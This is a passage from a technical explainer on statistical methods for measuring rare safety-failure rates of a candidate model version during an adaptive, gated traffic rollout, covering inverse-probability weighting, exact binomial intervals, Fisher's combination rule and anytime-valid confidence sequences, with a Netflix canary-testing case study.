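Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Its variance is about four times what it would be if the candidate received the same amount of traffic at random, because most failures happen on the prompts where the candidate's share of traffic is lowest. Sending the candidate fewer sensitive prompts protects users, but it also reduces the data most useful for measuring safety.

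A normal interval also requires the assignment probabilities to converge. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, found that with common contextual bandits they may never converge if the bandit's model of the outcomes is wrong. Their example uses LinUCB, which predicts each version's reward as a linear function of the features, adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the version with the highest total. The only feature is equally likely to be −4 or 1. The first version's average reward is 1/2 and the second's is 1/12, whatever the feature's value. LinUCB wrongly assumes that reward is proportional to the feature, so it fits a line through zero for each version.

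If the first version happens to run mostly when the feature is 1, its fitted line slopes upwards and predicts a negative reward at −4. LinUCB then avoids it at −4 and collects little data there to correct the line. If the first version instead runs mostly when the feature is −4, its line slopes downwards and LinUCB avoids it at 1. Both patterns reinforce themselves, although the first version is better in every case.

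In the revised paper, Guo and Xu (2026) ran this example 2,500 times for 10,000 steps each, with every assignment probability at least 1%. The probability of choosing a version at −4 ended up near one of two values, depending on chance early in the run. Unweighted estimates also clustered around two values. The IPW estimates centred on the truth, but their distribution was a mixture and not normal, so bounded weights alone do not guarantee a valid interval. When assignment was purely random, the estimates were normally distributed.

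The remedy has two parts, one for the analysis and one for the traffic rule. The analysis uses an *IPW-Z estimator*, which solves an equation in which each observation has a weight of one over its assignment probability. To estimate a failure rate, this can mean dividing the weighted number of failures by the weighted number of conversations. Its variance formula does not rely on a correct model of the outcomes. The resulting interval is valid in large samples if

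$$\frac{r_t}{\pi_t(X_t)}-\rho(X_t)\to0,$$

where $X_t$ stands for the features of conversation $t$, $\pi_t$ is the version's assignment probability, $r_t$ is a rate fixed in advance, and $\rho$ is a function that does not depend on chance in the rollout. In other words, the inverse probability for each kind of conversation must become predictable, apart from a known trend. This resembles Lai and Wei's stability condition, but it applies to probabilities and not to sample sizes.

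To meet the condition, Guo and Xu recommend traffic rules that respond smoothly to the predicted rewards and keep each version's probability above a constant floor. One example is Boltzmann exploration, where each version's probability is proportional to $\exp(s/\gamma)$, with $s$ its predicted reward and $\gamma$ a temperature. At a high temperature, a small change in the predictions changes the shares only slightly. This weakens the feedback between the two, so the algorithm settles on one pattern even if its model is wrong.

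In simulations of five environments, 95% intervals from the smooth rules and from random assignment contained the true value between 93% and 95% of the time. Coverage was slightly too low in two environments and too high in another under an epsilon-greedy rule that ignored the features and let its floor decay. In a simulation based on HeartSteps, a trial of phone prompts that encourage walking, coverage was between 94.6% and 95.1% under all four rules. None of the simulated outcomes resembled a rare failure.

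Ignoring the features also avoids the problem of a wrong outcome model. However, Guo and Xu's result for ordinary bandits with a decaying floor requires one version to be strictly better than the others, so it does not cover two equally safe versions. In that case, Thompson sampling's traffic shares are unpredictable even without features.

An alternative is to accept an unstable traffic rule and extend Hadad and colleagues' weights to features. The analyst then has to estimate the variance of a score, which depends on how often each kind of conversation leads to failure. Guo and Xu compared their estimator with two methods of this type. All three had coverage close to the target, and Guo and Xu's had lower variance in two of the five environments and about the same in the others. For safety failures, their approach also has the practical advantage of not needing a model of which prompts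 cause failures. Such a model is hard to fit when failures are rare.

A developer who has learned a routing rule may also want to know how much better it is than always using the incumbent. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) repeatedly learns a rule from the data so far and compares it with the baseline on the next observation. It gives less weight to later observations as the bandit concentrates on the versions that look best, and it allows assignment probabilities to shrink towards zero. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) instead aims to give an interval for the average outcome under an adaptive rule itself, which in a rollout would be the failure rate users experience while the gate is operating.

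## What changes when failures are rare?

A normal approximation needs enough failures, no matter how many conversations there are. When failures are rare, a version's failure count has a Poisson distribution whose standard deviation, $\sqrt\lambda$, and skewness (a measure of asymmetry), $1/\sqrt\lambda$, depend only on the expected number of failures, $\lambda$. A normal distribution has a skewness of zero, so the approximation improves as $\lambda$ grows.

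In stage 1 of the running example, the candidate is expected to fail once and has a 37% chance of not failing at all, in which case the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. Across repetitions of this stage, the interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. In stage 2, with ten expected failures, it contains the true rate 93% of the time. It lies entirely below the true rate in 6.7% of repetitions and entirely above it in 0.7%, so a developer is far more likely to understate the failure rate than to overstate it. In stage 3, with 50 expected failures, the interval contains the true rate 95% of the time.

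In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticised the ordinary interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), in tests of language models. They simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some intervals had zero width and others extended outside the range from 0 to 1. They accept the ordinary interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. That advice suits success rates of 20% or 80%, but when the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, even 10,000 conversations are too few for the ordinary interval to be reliable.

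Adaptive allocation makes failures even scarcer, because a candidate that loses traffic also produces fewer failures. If the candidate stays at 1% of traffic for all three stages, it has one expected failure per stage, and there is a 75% chance that at least one stage has none. BOLS and adaptive weighting solve the problem that cutting traffic creates, but they rely on a normal approximation, which needs the failures that the cut removes.

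The theorems behind these methods do not cover this case. The BOLS theorem and the results on Hadad and colleagues' weighted estimates and on stable bandit algorithms all assume that the failure rate stays constant as traffic grows, so none of them shows that coverage approaches 95% if the rate shrinks towards zero. If the expected number of failures per stage stays at one, the normal approximation fails, because the count remains Poisson however large the stage becomes. The BOLS theorem could probably be extended to rates that shrink slowly enough for the number of failures in every stage to keep growing, but that extension would not cover a candidate with a 1% share and one expected failure.

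### Intervals for a fixed sample

For a sample size chosen beforehand, the standard remedy is the *Clopper-Pearson* interval. Its upper end is the highest failure rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. Its lower end is the lowest rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate and sample size. When failures are rare, it is almost the same as the exact Poisson interval.

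The *Wilson* interval keeps the normal approximation but does not rely on the estimated standard error. It contains every rate $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error here comes from each possible rate $p$, not from the estimate, so the interval has a positive width even without failures. For 10,000 conversations, the three 95% intervals are as follows, in failures per 10,000:

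| Failures observed | Ordinary | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 7.9 | 1.6 to 10.3 | 1.1 to 10.2 |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide, but their recommendation is less convincing when failures are rare. With one expected failure, Wilson coverage is 92%, compared with 98% for Clopper-Pearson. With 0.17 expected failures, Wilson coverage falls to 84%, because a single failure puts the lower end above the true rate. Their Bayesian interval assumes that all failure rates from 0 to 100% are equally plausible before any data are collected. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, its lower end is 2.5 per million, so it can never contain the true rate of a model that fails once in a million conversations. Its upper end,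 which matters more for safety, is almost identical to that of Clopper-Pearson.

If there are no failures, a one-sided 95% upper limit is easy to calculate by hand. A version with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ conversations without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For stage 1, the limit is 3 per 10,000, three times the candidate's true rate. To bring it down to 1 per 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 conversations without a failure. A candidate with a true rate of 1 per 10,000 has only a 5% chance of achieving that.

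The guarantees for Clopper-Pearson and the rule of three require that the number of conversations does not depend on the failures. This is true of stage 1 alone, but not of the candidate's total. Suppose the running example has a single gate, which halts the candidate after three or more failures in stage 1. If the developer calculates a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower limit from all the candidate's data, that limit is above the true rate in nearly 6% of rollouts, when it should be above it in at most 5%.

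The guarantee can fail completely among promoted versions. If the gate requires no failures in the first stage, every version that passes has an upper limit of 3 per 10,000 at that point. A candidate with a true rate of 4 per 10,000 passes only 1.8% of the time, but if a developer publishes limits only for versions that pass, every limit published for this candidate at that point would be too low.

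### How much traffic a comparison takes

Suppose the developer wants to detect a candidate that fails at rate $p_1$ when the incumbent fails at rate $p_0$. For an even split and a two-sided 5% test, the usual formula for the number of conversations per version is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

The 0.84 gives the test a *power* of 80%, which is the probability of detecting a difference of this size. To distinguish 2 failures per 10,000 conversations from 1, each version needs about 235,000 conversations. The expected number of failures is then about 47 for the candidate and 24 for the incumbent. These expected counts are the same for any doubling of a rare failure rate, so distinguishing 2 per 100,000 from 1 takes ten times as many conversations.

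With an uneven split, the candidate needs somewhat fewer conversations of its own, but the rollout as a whole needs far more:

| Candidate share | Candidate conversations | All conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 235,000 | 471,000 |
| 10% | 166,000 | 1.7 million |
| 1% | 158,000 | 15.8 million |

At a 1% share of traffic, the developer would need about 16 stages of a million conversations to reliably detect a doubling of the failure rate. Most rollouts have too little traffic to detect smaller increases. Distinguishing 11 failures per 100,000 conversations from 10 takes about 16.5 million conversations per version, even when traffic is split equally.

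An even split is close to the best one. *Neyman allocation* gives the most precise estimate of the margin by assigning each version a share of traffic proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes. If the candidate fails in 2 of every 10,000 conversations and the other version fails in 1, the candidate would get 59% of the traffic, and the rollout would need only 3% fewer conversations than an even split to reach the same precision.

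A trial that learns this split from its own results can also produce many false alarms. In *A computational method for type I error rate control*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2025) calculated that when two equally good treatments had success rates close to 0 or 1, the ordinary 5% test found a difference between them about 15% of the time, with either 50 or 250 participants. Near these extremes, small differences in the estimates have a large effect on the split. Estimated success rates of 50% and 52% give an even split, but 97% and 99% put 63% of participants on the treatment with the lower rate. With exact tests, which keep false alarms below 5%, the adaptive design gained at most about 2 percentage points of power over an even split, and it lost about 20 points with 50 participants and success rates of 1% and 20%.

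### Comparing versions by their failures alone

A developer can compare two versions without a normal approximation by looking only at the conversations that failed. Suppose that software sends each conversation in a stage to the candidate with probability $e$, and that the candidate fails $r$ times as often as the incumbent, whose failure rate is $p$. A conversation then goes to the candidate and fails with probability $e\,rp$, or goes to the incumbent and fails with probability $(1-e)\,p$. The probability that a given failure came from the candidate is therefore

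$$\theta=\frac{e\,rp}{e\,rp+(1-e)\,p}=\frac{er}{er+1-e}.$$

If the stage has $m$ failures in total, the candidate's number of failures follows a binomial distribution with $m$ trials and probability $\theta$. If the failure rates are equal, $r=1$ and $\theta$ is the candidate's share. If the software fixes each version's number of conversations instead of assigning each one independently, the binomial distribution is still a very good approximation for rare failures. The incumbent's rate $p$ cancels out, so it can change during the stage as long as the ratio $r$ stays the same.

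In *Optimal inference via confidence distributions for two-by-two tables modelled as Poisson pairs*, Cunen and Hjort (2026) derive the same distribution for rare side effects in drug trials. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) uses that distribution to test whether two processes fail equally often, with observation time in place of traffic.

In stage 1 of the running example, the candidate has a 1% share. If there are 100 failures in total and the versions are equally safe, about one should come from the candidate. Suppose there are four. The one-sided p-value is the probability of four or more:

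$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{100}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{100-k}=0.018.$$

The developer thus has some evidence that the candidate is less safe. Four is the smallest number that would count as evidence at the 5% level. A candidate that fails ten times as often as the incumbent would reach that number 99% of the time, but one that fails twice as often would reach it only 14% of the time, so Stage 1 would usually miss it.

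To get an interval for the ratio, the developer first calculates the Clopper-Pearson interval for $\theta$. With 4 failures out of 100, it runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. Solving the earlier equation for $r$ gives

$$r=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\times\frac{1-e}{e},$$

so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.1 to 10.9. *Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals* (2009) describes this conversion for two Poisson counts with equal exposure. Multiplying $r-1$ by the incumbent's failure rate turns the ratio into a margin. The incumbent has 96 failures in 990,000 conversations, so the margin would be between about 0.1 and 9.6 per 10,000, without allowing for the uncertainty in the incumbent's rate.

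### Combining exact results from several stages

As with BOLS, the developer can combine the stages by a rule chosen before the rollout. The inverse-normal rule works badly when failures are rare. If the candidate has no failures in a stage, the one-sided p-value for that stage is 1, which the rule converts to minus infinity. No number of failures in later stages could then count against the candidate. In 37% of rollouts, the candidate would have no failures in stage 1.

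Fisher's product rule avoids this problem. For $T$ stages, it calculates

$$F=-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with $2T$ degrees of freedom. A p-value of 1 adds nothing to $F$. The rule remains valid when shares depend on earlier results, because binomial p-values meet the p-clud condition. They tend to be larger than uniform ones, since a count can take only whole values.

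Suppose a lenient gate lets the candidate continue after its four failures, and the rollout produces these results:

| Stage | Candidate share | All failures | Candidate failures | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 10% | 100 | 13 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 50% | 100 | 55 | 0.184 |

Fisher's rule gives $F=14.6$ and a combined p-value of 0.023. The inverse-normal rule gives 0.013 with equal coefficients and 0.062 with the coefficients for the planned ramp. A developer who saw the data first could therefore pick whichever rule gave the conclusion they wanted.

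To find an interval for the ratio, the developer repeats the test for every possible value of $r$, replacing the share in each stage with the $\theta$ for that $r$. Each test gives two combined p-values, one for whether the candidate had too many failures for that ratio and one for whether it had too few. The 95% interval contains every ratio for which both are above 2.5%. In this example, it runs from just above 1 to about 2.0.

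If the developer halts the rollout early, they can count each missing stage as a p-value of 1. The guarantee still holds, but the combined p-value can be much larger. If the developer had halted after stage 1, the combined p-value would be 0.24, although the p-value for that stage alone is 0.018.

Cunen and Hjort combine studies more efficiently by adding up all the events in the treatment groups, given the total number of events in each study. For six trials of the heart drug lidocaine, their 95% interval for the ratio of death rates runs from 1.01 to 3.01. Their method also handles studies where one group has no events. Many analysts add half an event to such studies, which can cause a large bias. But the method assumes the studies are independent. In a gated ramp, the candidate's failures in one stage affect its share of traffic in the next, so its total failures across stages no longer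 have the distribution the method relies on.

### Exact methods from adaptive trials

Medical statisticians have studied exact inference for adaptive trials since at least 1990, mostly for tests rather than confidence intervals. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies from health research, 21 of which had yes-or-no outcomes. Only three used exact or conditional tests. Interval coverage was relevant to 12 studies, but only five measured it.

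Baas, Jacko and Villar (2024), in *Exact statistical analysis for response-adaptive clinical trials*, developed exact tests that take the allocation rule into account. In terms of a rollout, let the candidate have $x_1$ failures in $n_1$ conversations and the incumbent $x_0$ in $n_0$. The probability of this final result is

$$g\;p_1^{x_1}(1-p_1)^{n_1-x_1}\;p_0^{x_0}(1-p_0)^{n_0-x_0}.$$

The factor $g$ counts the sequences of assignments and outcomes that could lead to this result, weighting each by how likely the traffic rule is to make those assignments. It does not depend on the failure rates. If the two rates are equal and the total number of conversations is fixed, the other factors depend only on the total number of failures. Given that total, $g$ alone determines how likely each result is, so the developer can calculate an exact p-value.

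This approach can handle batches, early stopping and delayed outcomes, but the allocation rule must be explicit enough to compute. It also assumes that success rates stay constant over time. The calculation is practical for up to about 1,000 participants on a computer with 64 GB of memory. A single stage of the running example has a million conversations.

Baas and colleagues also showed that Fisher's exact test, which treats the sample sizes as fixed, is no longer exact under adaptive allocation. In one adaptive design, it produced too many false positives when success rates were high and failures were therefore rare.

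The investigators of ARREST, a trial of two treatments for cardiac arrest, planned to stop once the probability that one treatment was better reached 0.986. They chose this threshold using simulations that assumed 12% survival under both treatments. A reanalysis found that the false positive rate would have risen to about 8% at higher survival rates, and that keeping it below 5% at every survival rate required a threshold of 0.992. The trial stopped after its first 30 participants with a probability of 0.9861, which would not have met the stricter threshold. A developer who uses simulations to set a gate should therefore try a range of failure rates, not just the expected one.

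Statisticians disagree about whether an exact analysis should treat the final sample sizes as given. Lane (2019), in *Conditional Information and Inference in Response-Adaptive Allocation Designs*, explains the objection that the sample sizes depend on the success rates. In a rollout, a candidate that ends with only 10,000 conversations probably had a bad first stage, and an analysis that treats this number as given ignores that evidence. Several researchers have concluded that considering all possible sample sizes is better. Lane found exceptions, and in most of the cases examined, intervals that treated the sample sizes as given were narrower. The binomial comparison within each stage avoids this dispute because the developer sets the share before seeing any of that stage's outcomes.

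The options for intervals are more limited. Robertson and colleagues note that none of the standard intervals for the difference between two proportions can account for an adaptive design. They also describe a bootstrap for trials with adaptive allocation. The analyst simulates the allocation rule many times, treating the observed success rates as the true ones, and takes the middle 95% of the simulated estimates. If the candidate had no failures, it has none in any simulation, so the interval for its failure rate again runs from 0 to 0.

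*Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* (Zhang, 2026) gives an exact interval for the margin itself that relies only on random assignment. In a rollout, nobody knows whether the other version would have failed in the same conversation. The interval includes a margin if at least one possible combination of these missing outcomes would produce that margin and is compatible with the data. The method applies to experiments with fixed assignment probabilities, so a developer could use it for one stage at a time. For a stage of a million conversations, it needs at most about 160 tests with an even split but on the order of a trillion with unequal shares, because the number of tests then grows with the square of the number of conversations. This makes the method practical for the 50% stage but not for the 1% stage, where the normal approximation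 is worst.

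## Which intervals hold at every look and under any traffic rule?

An exact interval for one stage is valid if the developer calculates it once, at the end of the stage. But developers watch a dashboard and may halt a rollout as soon as an interval looks alarming. Each look adds another chance that an interval misses the true rate. With five evenly spaced looks at a growing sample, the probability that at least one ordinary 95% interval misses is 14%. With 20 looks, it is 25%, and if the developer never stops looking, an interval is certain to miss eventually.

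Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 comparisons of two identical versions in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. They tested for a difference at the 5% significance level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests raised false alarms in most of the comparisons, Kolmogorov-Smirnov in 64 and Mann-Whitney in 57. A test designed for continuous monitoring raised none.

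A *confidence sequence* allows for all these looks. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals $C_1,C_2,\dots$, one for each sample size, that satisfies

$$P(p\in C_n\text{ for all }n\ge1)\ge1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is 5% for a 95% sequence. An ordinary interval has 95% coverage at each sample size taken separately. They prove that the stronger condition is equivalent to valid coverage at any stopping time, however the developer chooses it from the data.

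This also deals with adaptive allocation. When the candidate's conversations are taken in the order it receives them, the traffic rule determines when the next one arrives and how many there are, but not whether that next conversation fails. A gate that reacts to failures therefore only affects which of the intervals the developer reports, and there is a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true rate.

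### Betting against a failure rate

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) explains the construction through gambling. For every possible failure rate $p$, an imaginary sceptic starts with \$1 and bets that $p$ is wrong, but can never go into debt. If $p$ is right, the bets are fair, so the sceptic's wealth is a *nonnegative martingale*, meaning it never falls below zero and its expected value after the next bet, given the past, equals its present value.

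By *Ville's inequality*, a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$, suppose the sceptic starts with \$1 and stops betting once they have \$20. Fair bets cannot raise the sceptic's average wealth above \$1, but if the sceptic reached \$20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above \$1. The 95% confidence sequence consists of every rate against which the sceptic currently has less than \$20.

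One way to bet is to pick another rate, $q$. After each of the candidate's conversations, the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by $q/p$ if the conversation failed and by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ if it did not. If $p$ is the true rate, the expected multiplier is

$$p\,\frac qp+(1-p)\,\frac{1-q}{1-p}=1.$$

When a conversation goes to the incumbent, the wealth stays the same. This calculation doesn't use the candidate's share of traffic. The developer can set that share by a gate, a bandit algorithm or unrecorded judgement, and can stop at any time, as long as every decision uses only past results. The method requires random assignment, so that the candidate's next conversation fails with probability $p$ whatever happened before.

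### A sequence for one version's failure rate

The sceptic doesn't know which $q$ to bet on, and can instead divide the first dollar among all possible values. A Beta$(a,b)$ distribution is a convenient way to divide it. After $x$ failures in $n$ conversations, the total wealth is the average over all these bets:

$$M_n(p)=\frac{B(a+x,\;b+n-x)}{B(a,b)\;p^x(1-p)^{n-x}},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. Each separate bet is a nonnegative martingale, so the average is one too. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, derive the general formula for outcomes with any number of categories, and this is the case with two.

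For a Beta$(1,b)$ mixture and no failures, solving $M_n(p)=20$ gives an upper limit of about

$$\frac{\ln 20+\ln(1+n/b)}{n}.$$

The first term alone is the rule of three. The second raises the limit so that it holds at every look. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the 95% upper limit is 12.2 per 10,000 with a uniform mixture ($b=1$) and 5.4 with $b=1{,}000$, compared with 3.0 for a single planned look. The uniform mixture gives a higher limit because it puts almost all its weight on failure rates far above anything plausible.

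The developer must choose the mixture before seeing the data, because Ville's inequality applies only if the sceptic divides the money before the bets are settled. Someone who waited until there were no failures would pick an enormous $b$ and get a limit of 3.0, which is the rule of three, with no protection against repeated looks. Committing to an enormous $b$ in advance can make the upper limit much higher if failures do occur. With 61 failures in 610,000 conversations, the limit is 31 per 100,000 for $b=1{,}000{,}000$, twice the 15.4 for $b=1{,}000$.

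The confidence sequence, like the earlier exact limits, guarantees coverage over all rollouts together, not among promoted versions alone. If a gate promotes the candidate in half of all rollouts, a 95% sequence can miss the true failure rate in up to 10% of the rollouts that end in promotion.

### When the failure rate drifts

The beta mixture assumes a constant failure rate. Howard and colleagues' methods can cover an average that changes over time. Each observation has an expected value given the past, and the methods cover the mean of these expected values over the observations so far. For a version in a rollout, this is its average failure rate over the conversations it received. In the earlier example of drifting rates, the candidate's average is 14.0 per 100,000 at the end of the ramp.

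For rare failures, a convenient sequence of this kind comes from Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*. They bet on how many times higher or lower the true rate is than the rate under test. This lets them test a cumulative expected count without knowing how the rate moved along the way. With $S$ the expected number of failures so far, $x$ the observed number and their tuning constant set to 1, the sceptic's wealth is

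$$M(S)=\frac{x!\;e^{S}}{(1+S)^{1+x}}.$$

The interval contains every $S$ for which this is below 20. Dividing its limits by the number of conversations gives an interval for the rate. After 10,000 conversations with no failures, the upper limit is 4.7 per 10,000.

Lindon and Kallus state their theorem for rates that follow a set function of time, which does not include traffic that responds to failures. The argument still works if one goes through it conversation by conversation. Suppose the sceptic bets that failures are $s$ times as common as claimed. If the next conversation fails with probability $p_i$, the wealth is multiplied by $s^{Y_i}e^{-(s-1)p_i}$, where $Y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The expected multiplier is

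$$\bigl(1+(s-1)p_i\bigr)\,e^{-(s-1)p_i}\le1.$$

The wealth therefore can't grow on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*, so Ville's inequality still applies. Averaging over $s$ with a gamma distribution gives their formula. The argument doesn't use the share or require a constant rate, so this gamma mixture is a safer default than the beta mixture when failures are rare.

### Comparing two versions

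The simplest way to build a confidence sequence for the margin is to compute a separate 97.5% sequence for each version. There is at least a 95% chance that both sequences are correct at every look, so the developer can get the margin's lower limit by subtracting the second version's upper limit from the first version's lower limit, and its upper limit by subtracting the second's lower limit from the first's upper limit. If the running example goes exactly as expected, the gamma mixture gives an interval for the margin from −6.3 to 7.2 per 100,000.

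Lindon and Kallus avoid splitting the error by multiplying the two sceptics' wealths and keeping every pair of expected counts for which the product stays below 20. They assume that the two versions' failures are independent. A gate can violate this assumption, but the product remains valid because each conversation changes only one wealth. In the example, the interval for the margin shrinks to [−5.2, 6.5]. BOLS gives ±3.8, but only for a fixed number of stages and with a normal approximation.

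If failure rates drift, these sequences compare averages over different periods, because the two versions received their traffic at different times. Lindon and Malek avoid this problem by looking only at which version each failure came from. They assume that drift multiplies every version's failure rate by the same factor, as when unusual usage doubles them all. That factor cancels out, as it did in the binomial comparison within a stage, so the developer can apply the beta mixture to $\theta$, the probability that a given failure came from the candidate, instead of to the failure rate.

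Lindon and Malek give three forms of the test. The multinomial form compares counts with fixed probabilities, for example to check whether the software is splitting traffic as intended. The Bernoulli form compares yes-or-no outcomes whose probabilities vary over time, and it doesn't require a record of conversations without failures. The Poisson form needs only a log of when each version's failures occurred.

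One of their case studies compares two versions of a streaming company's sign-up process. They first assumed constant success rates and kept only the values that every interval so far had included. Eventually no value was left, which would have been very unlikely with constant rates, so the rates had probably changed. When they assumed only that the ratio between the rates was constant, the problem disappeared, and they could pick the better version after about one week instead of the planned nine.

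The paper assumes fixed assignment probabilities and mentions adaptive ones only as an extension. To extend this test to adaptive probabilities, the sceptic bets on each failure at odds based on the current traffic share. Conversations without failures leave the sceptic's wealth unchanged. The bets remain fair even if earlier failures determined the share, as long as the ratio of the two failure rates is constant.

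The same data give weaker evidence under this method than in a single planned test. In the earlier example, the candidate had 4 of the 100 failures in stage 1 with 1% of the traffic, and a single planned test gave a p-value of 0.018. Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating the mixture near the value under test. With a Beta$(1,99)$ mixture, whose mean is 1%, the sceptic would have only \$2.10. The sceptic would need seven candidate failures among the 100 to exceed \$20 at that point. A candidate that fails ten times as often as the incumbent has an 82% chance of producing at least seven, and a 99% chance of producing at least the four needed for the single test.

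In return, the developer can react to a disaster immediately. If the first four failures all came from the candidate, the sceptic would have \$22.60, which is enough for the developer to halt.

Fisher's rule gave a p-value of 0.023 for the three stages of that example combined. A sceptic who had known in advance that the best-fitting ratio was about 1.4 would have ended with \$5.40, and no mixture over constant ratios could do better. A developer using this method would therefore need more data before concluding that the candidate is less safe.

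### Netflix's canary tests

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian developed their tests at Netflix, where engineers had been repeating fixed-sample tests during canary releases to catch faults early. One metric the engineers monitor is the delay between pressing play and the start of a video. A new version might make the longest delays longer without changing the mean, so the tests use a confidence sequence for the whole distribution of delays under each version. They raise an alarm when the two sequences no longer overlap.

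In their first case study, a new version of the client application increased this delay. The p-value, which remains valid however often someone checks it, fell below 0.01 after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, the 99% confidence band for the increase in the median delay ran from 11 to 255 milliseconds. In the second case, a bug prevented videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11.08 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the previous tests would have taken 30 minutes or more to detect either fault.

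These intervals also let the developer stop once the difference is provably smaller than a chosen tolerance. Without such a rule, a test of two equally good versions might never end. A gated ramp could apply a similar rule, raising the candidate's share only once the upper limit for the margin is below a set tolerance.

The traffic split could have been adaptive in only one of the two case studies. The sequences for delays hold for every combination of sample sizes, so a developer could change the split in response to results as long as the distributions stayed the same. The test for successful starts assumes that the times between events follow a fixed distribution. Raising a version's share of traffic from 1% to 10% breaks this assumption, because its events then arrive ten times as often. Lindon and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for frequent events and short tests, but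 less so for rare events, and suggest Lindon and Malek's comparison of counts as an alternative.

The time to an alarm depends on how quickly failures accumulate, so safety monitoring cannot be expected to raise one within seconds. Netflix's metrics produce events continuously, whereas the candidate in stage 1 of the running example is expected to fail once in 10,000 conversations.

### Severity scores and assignment probabilities

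A developer might score each conversation from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very harmful) instead of recording only whether it failed. For independent scores in this range with a constant mean, one of Howard and colleagues' formulas gives a sequence of half-width

$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n)+0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

It allows for the largest variance possible in that range, so after 610,000 conversations the half-width is still 277 per 100,000, nearly 28 times the failure rate in the running example. A useful sequence for rare harm must adapt to the much smaller variance of the real data, as their *empirical-Bernstein* sequence does.

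Betting is another way to adapt. A sceptic bets against a candidate mean $m$, choosing each stake $\lambda_i$ from past data, and the score $X_i$ of each conversation multiplies the sceptic's wealth by $1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)$. The interval contains every $m$ for which the wealth stays below $1/\alpha$ (*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, 2023). The bets on failures described earlier are a special case. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) found that betting outperformed the other methods it compared on skewed data with a small variance.

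The same approach works for inverse-probability scores, which a developer needs if the candidate's share depends on the prompt. Karampatziakis and colleagues constructed confidence sequences for a fixed assignment rule, and proposed a "gated deployment" in which a new rule replaces the current one only once the data show it is better. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, extended these sequences to assignment probabilities that depend on past results. The developer must know each probability, but doesn't need to know how small it might become later. UCB rules do not qualify, because they choose the next version without randomness.

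With the earlier IPW score $\Gamma_t$, the multiplier is $1+\lambda_t(\Gamma_t-p)$. The score is never negative, so a stake $\lambda_t$ between 0 and $1/p$ keeps the wealth nonnegative. Betting that the true rate is higher than $p$ gives the sequence's lower limit. For the upper limit, Waudby-Smith and colleagues apply the same procedure to the rate of safe conversations.

Rare failures make this step difficult. The IPW estimate of the rate of safe conversations is very noisy unless the analyst predicts that every conversation will be safe, as in the AIPW score. But with that prediction, a single failure at a 1% share lowers the score by 100, so the sceptic must keep each stake below about 1/101 to avoid debt. With half that stake throughout and no failures in stage 1, the 95% upper limit is 6.1 per 10,000, only slightly worse than the beta mixture's 5.4.

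This betting sequence also assumes a constant failure rate. In a simulation where the rate changed abruptly after 1,000 observations, the sequence no longer contained the true average. Waudby-Smith and colleagues offer a second sequence for the running average, which holds however the rate changes, as long as the rollout's assignments and outcomes do not cause the change. It counts every conversation equally, including those that went to the incumbent. In the drifting example, it would cover the rate of 10.0 on all traffic, not the 14.0 on the candidate's own traffic. As with the beta mixture, the tuning constant for this sequence must not depend on the data.

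*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses these sequences to compare several assignment rules at once. With $m$ rules, each sequence gets an error probability of $\alpha/m$, and the developer drops a rule once its best plausible result is worse than another rule's worst plausible result. A constant minimum share of traffic limits the variance of the scores, so the intervals still shrink at nearly the usual rate.

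### The cost in width and delay

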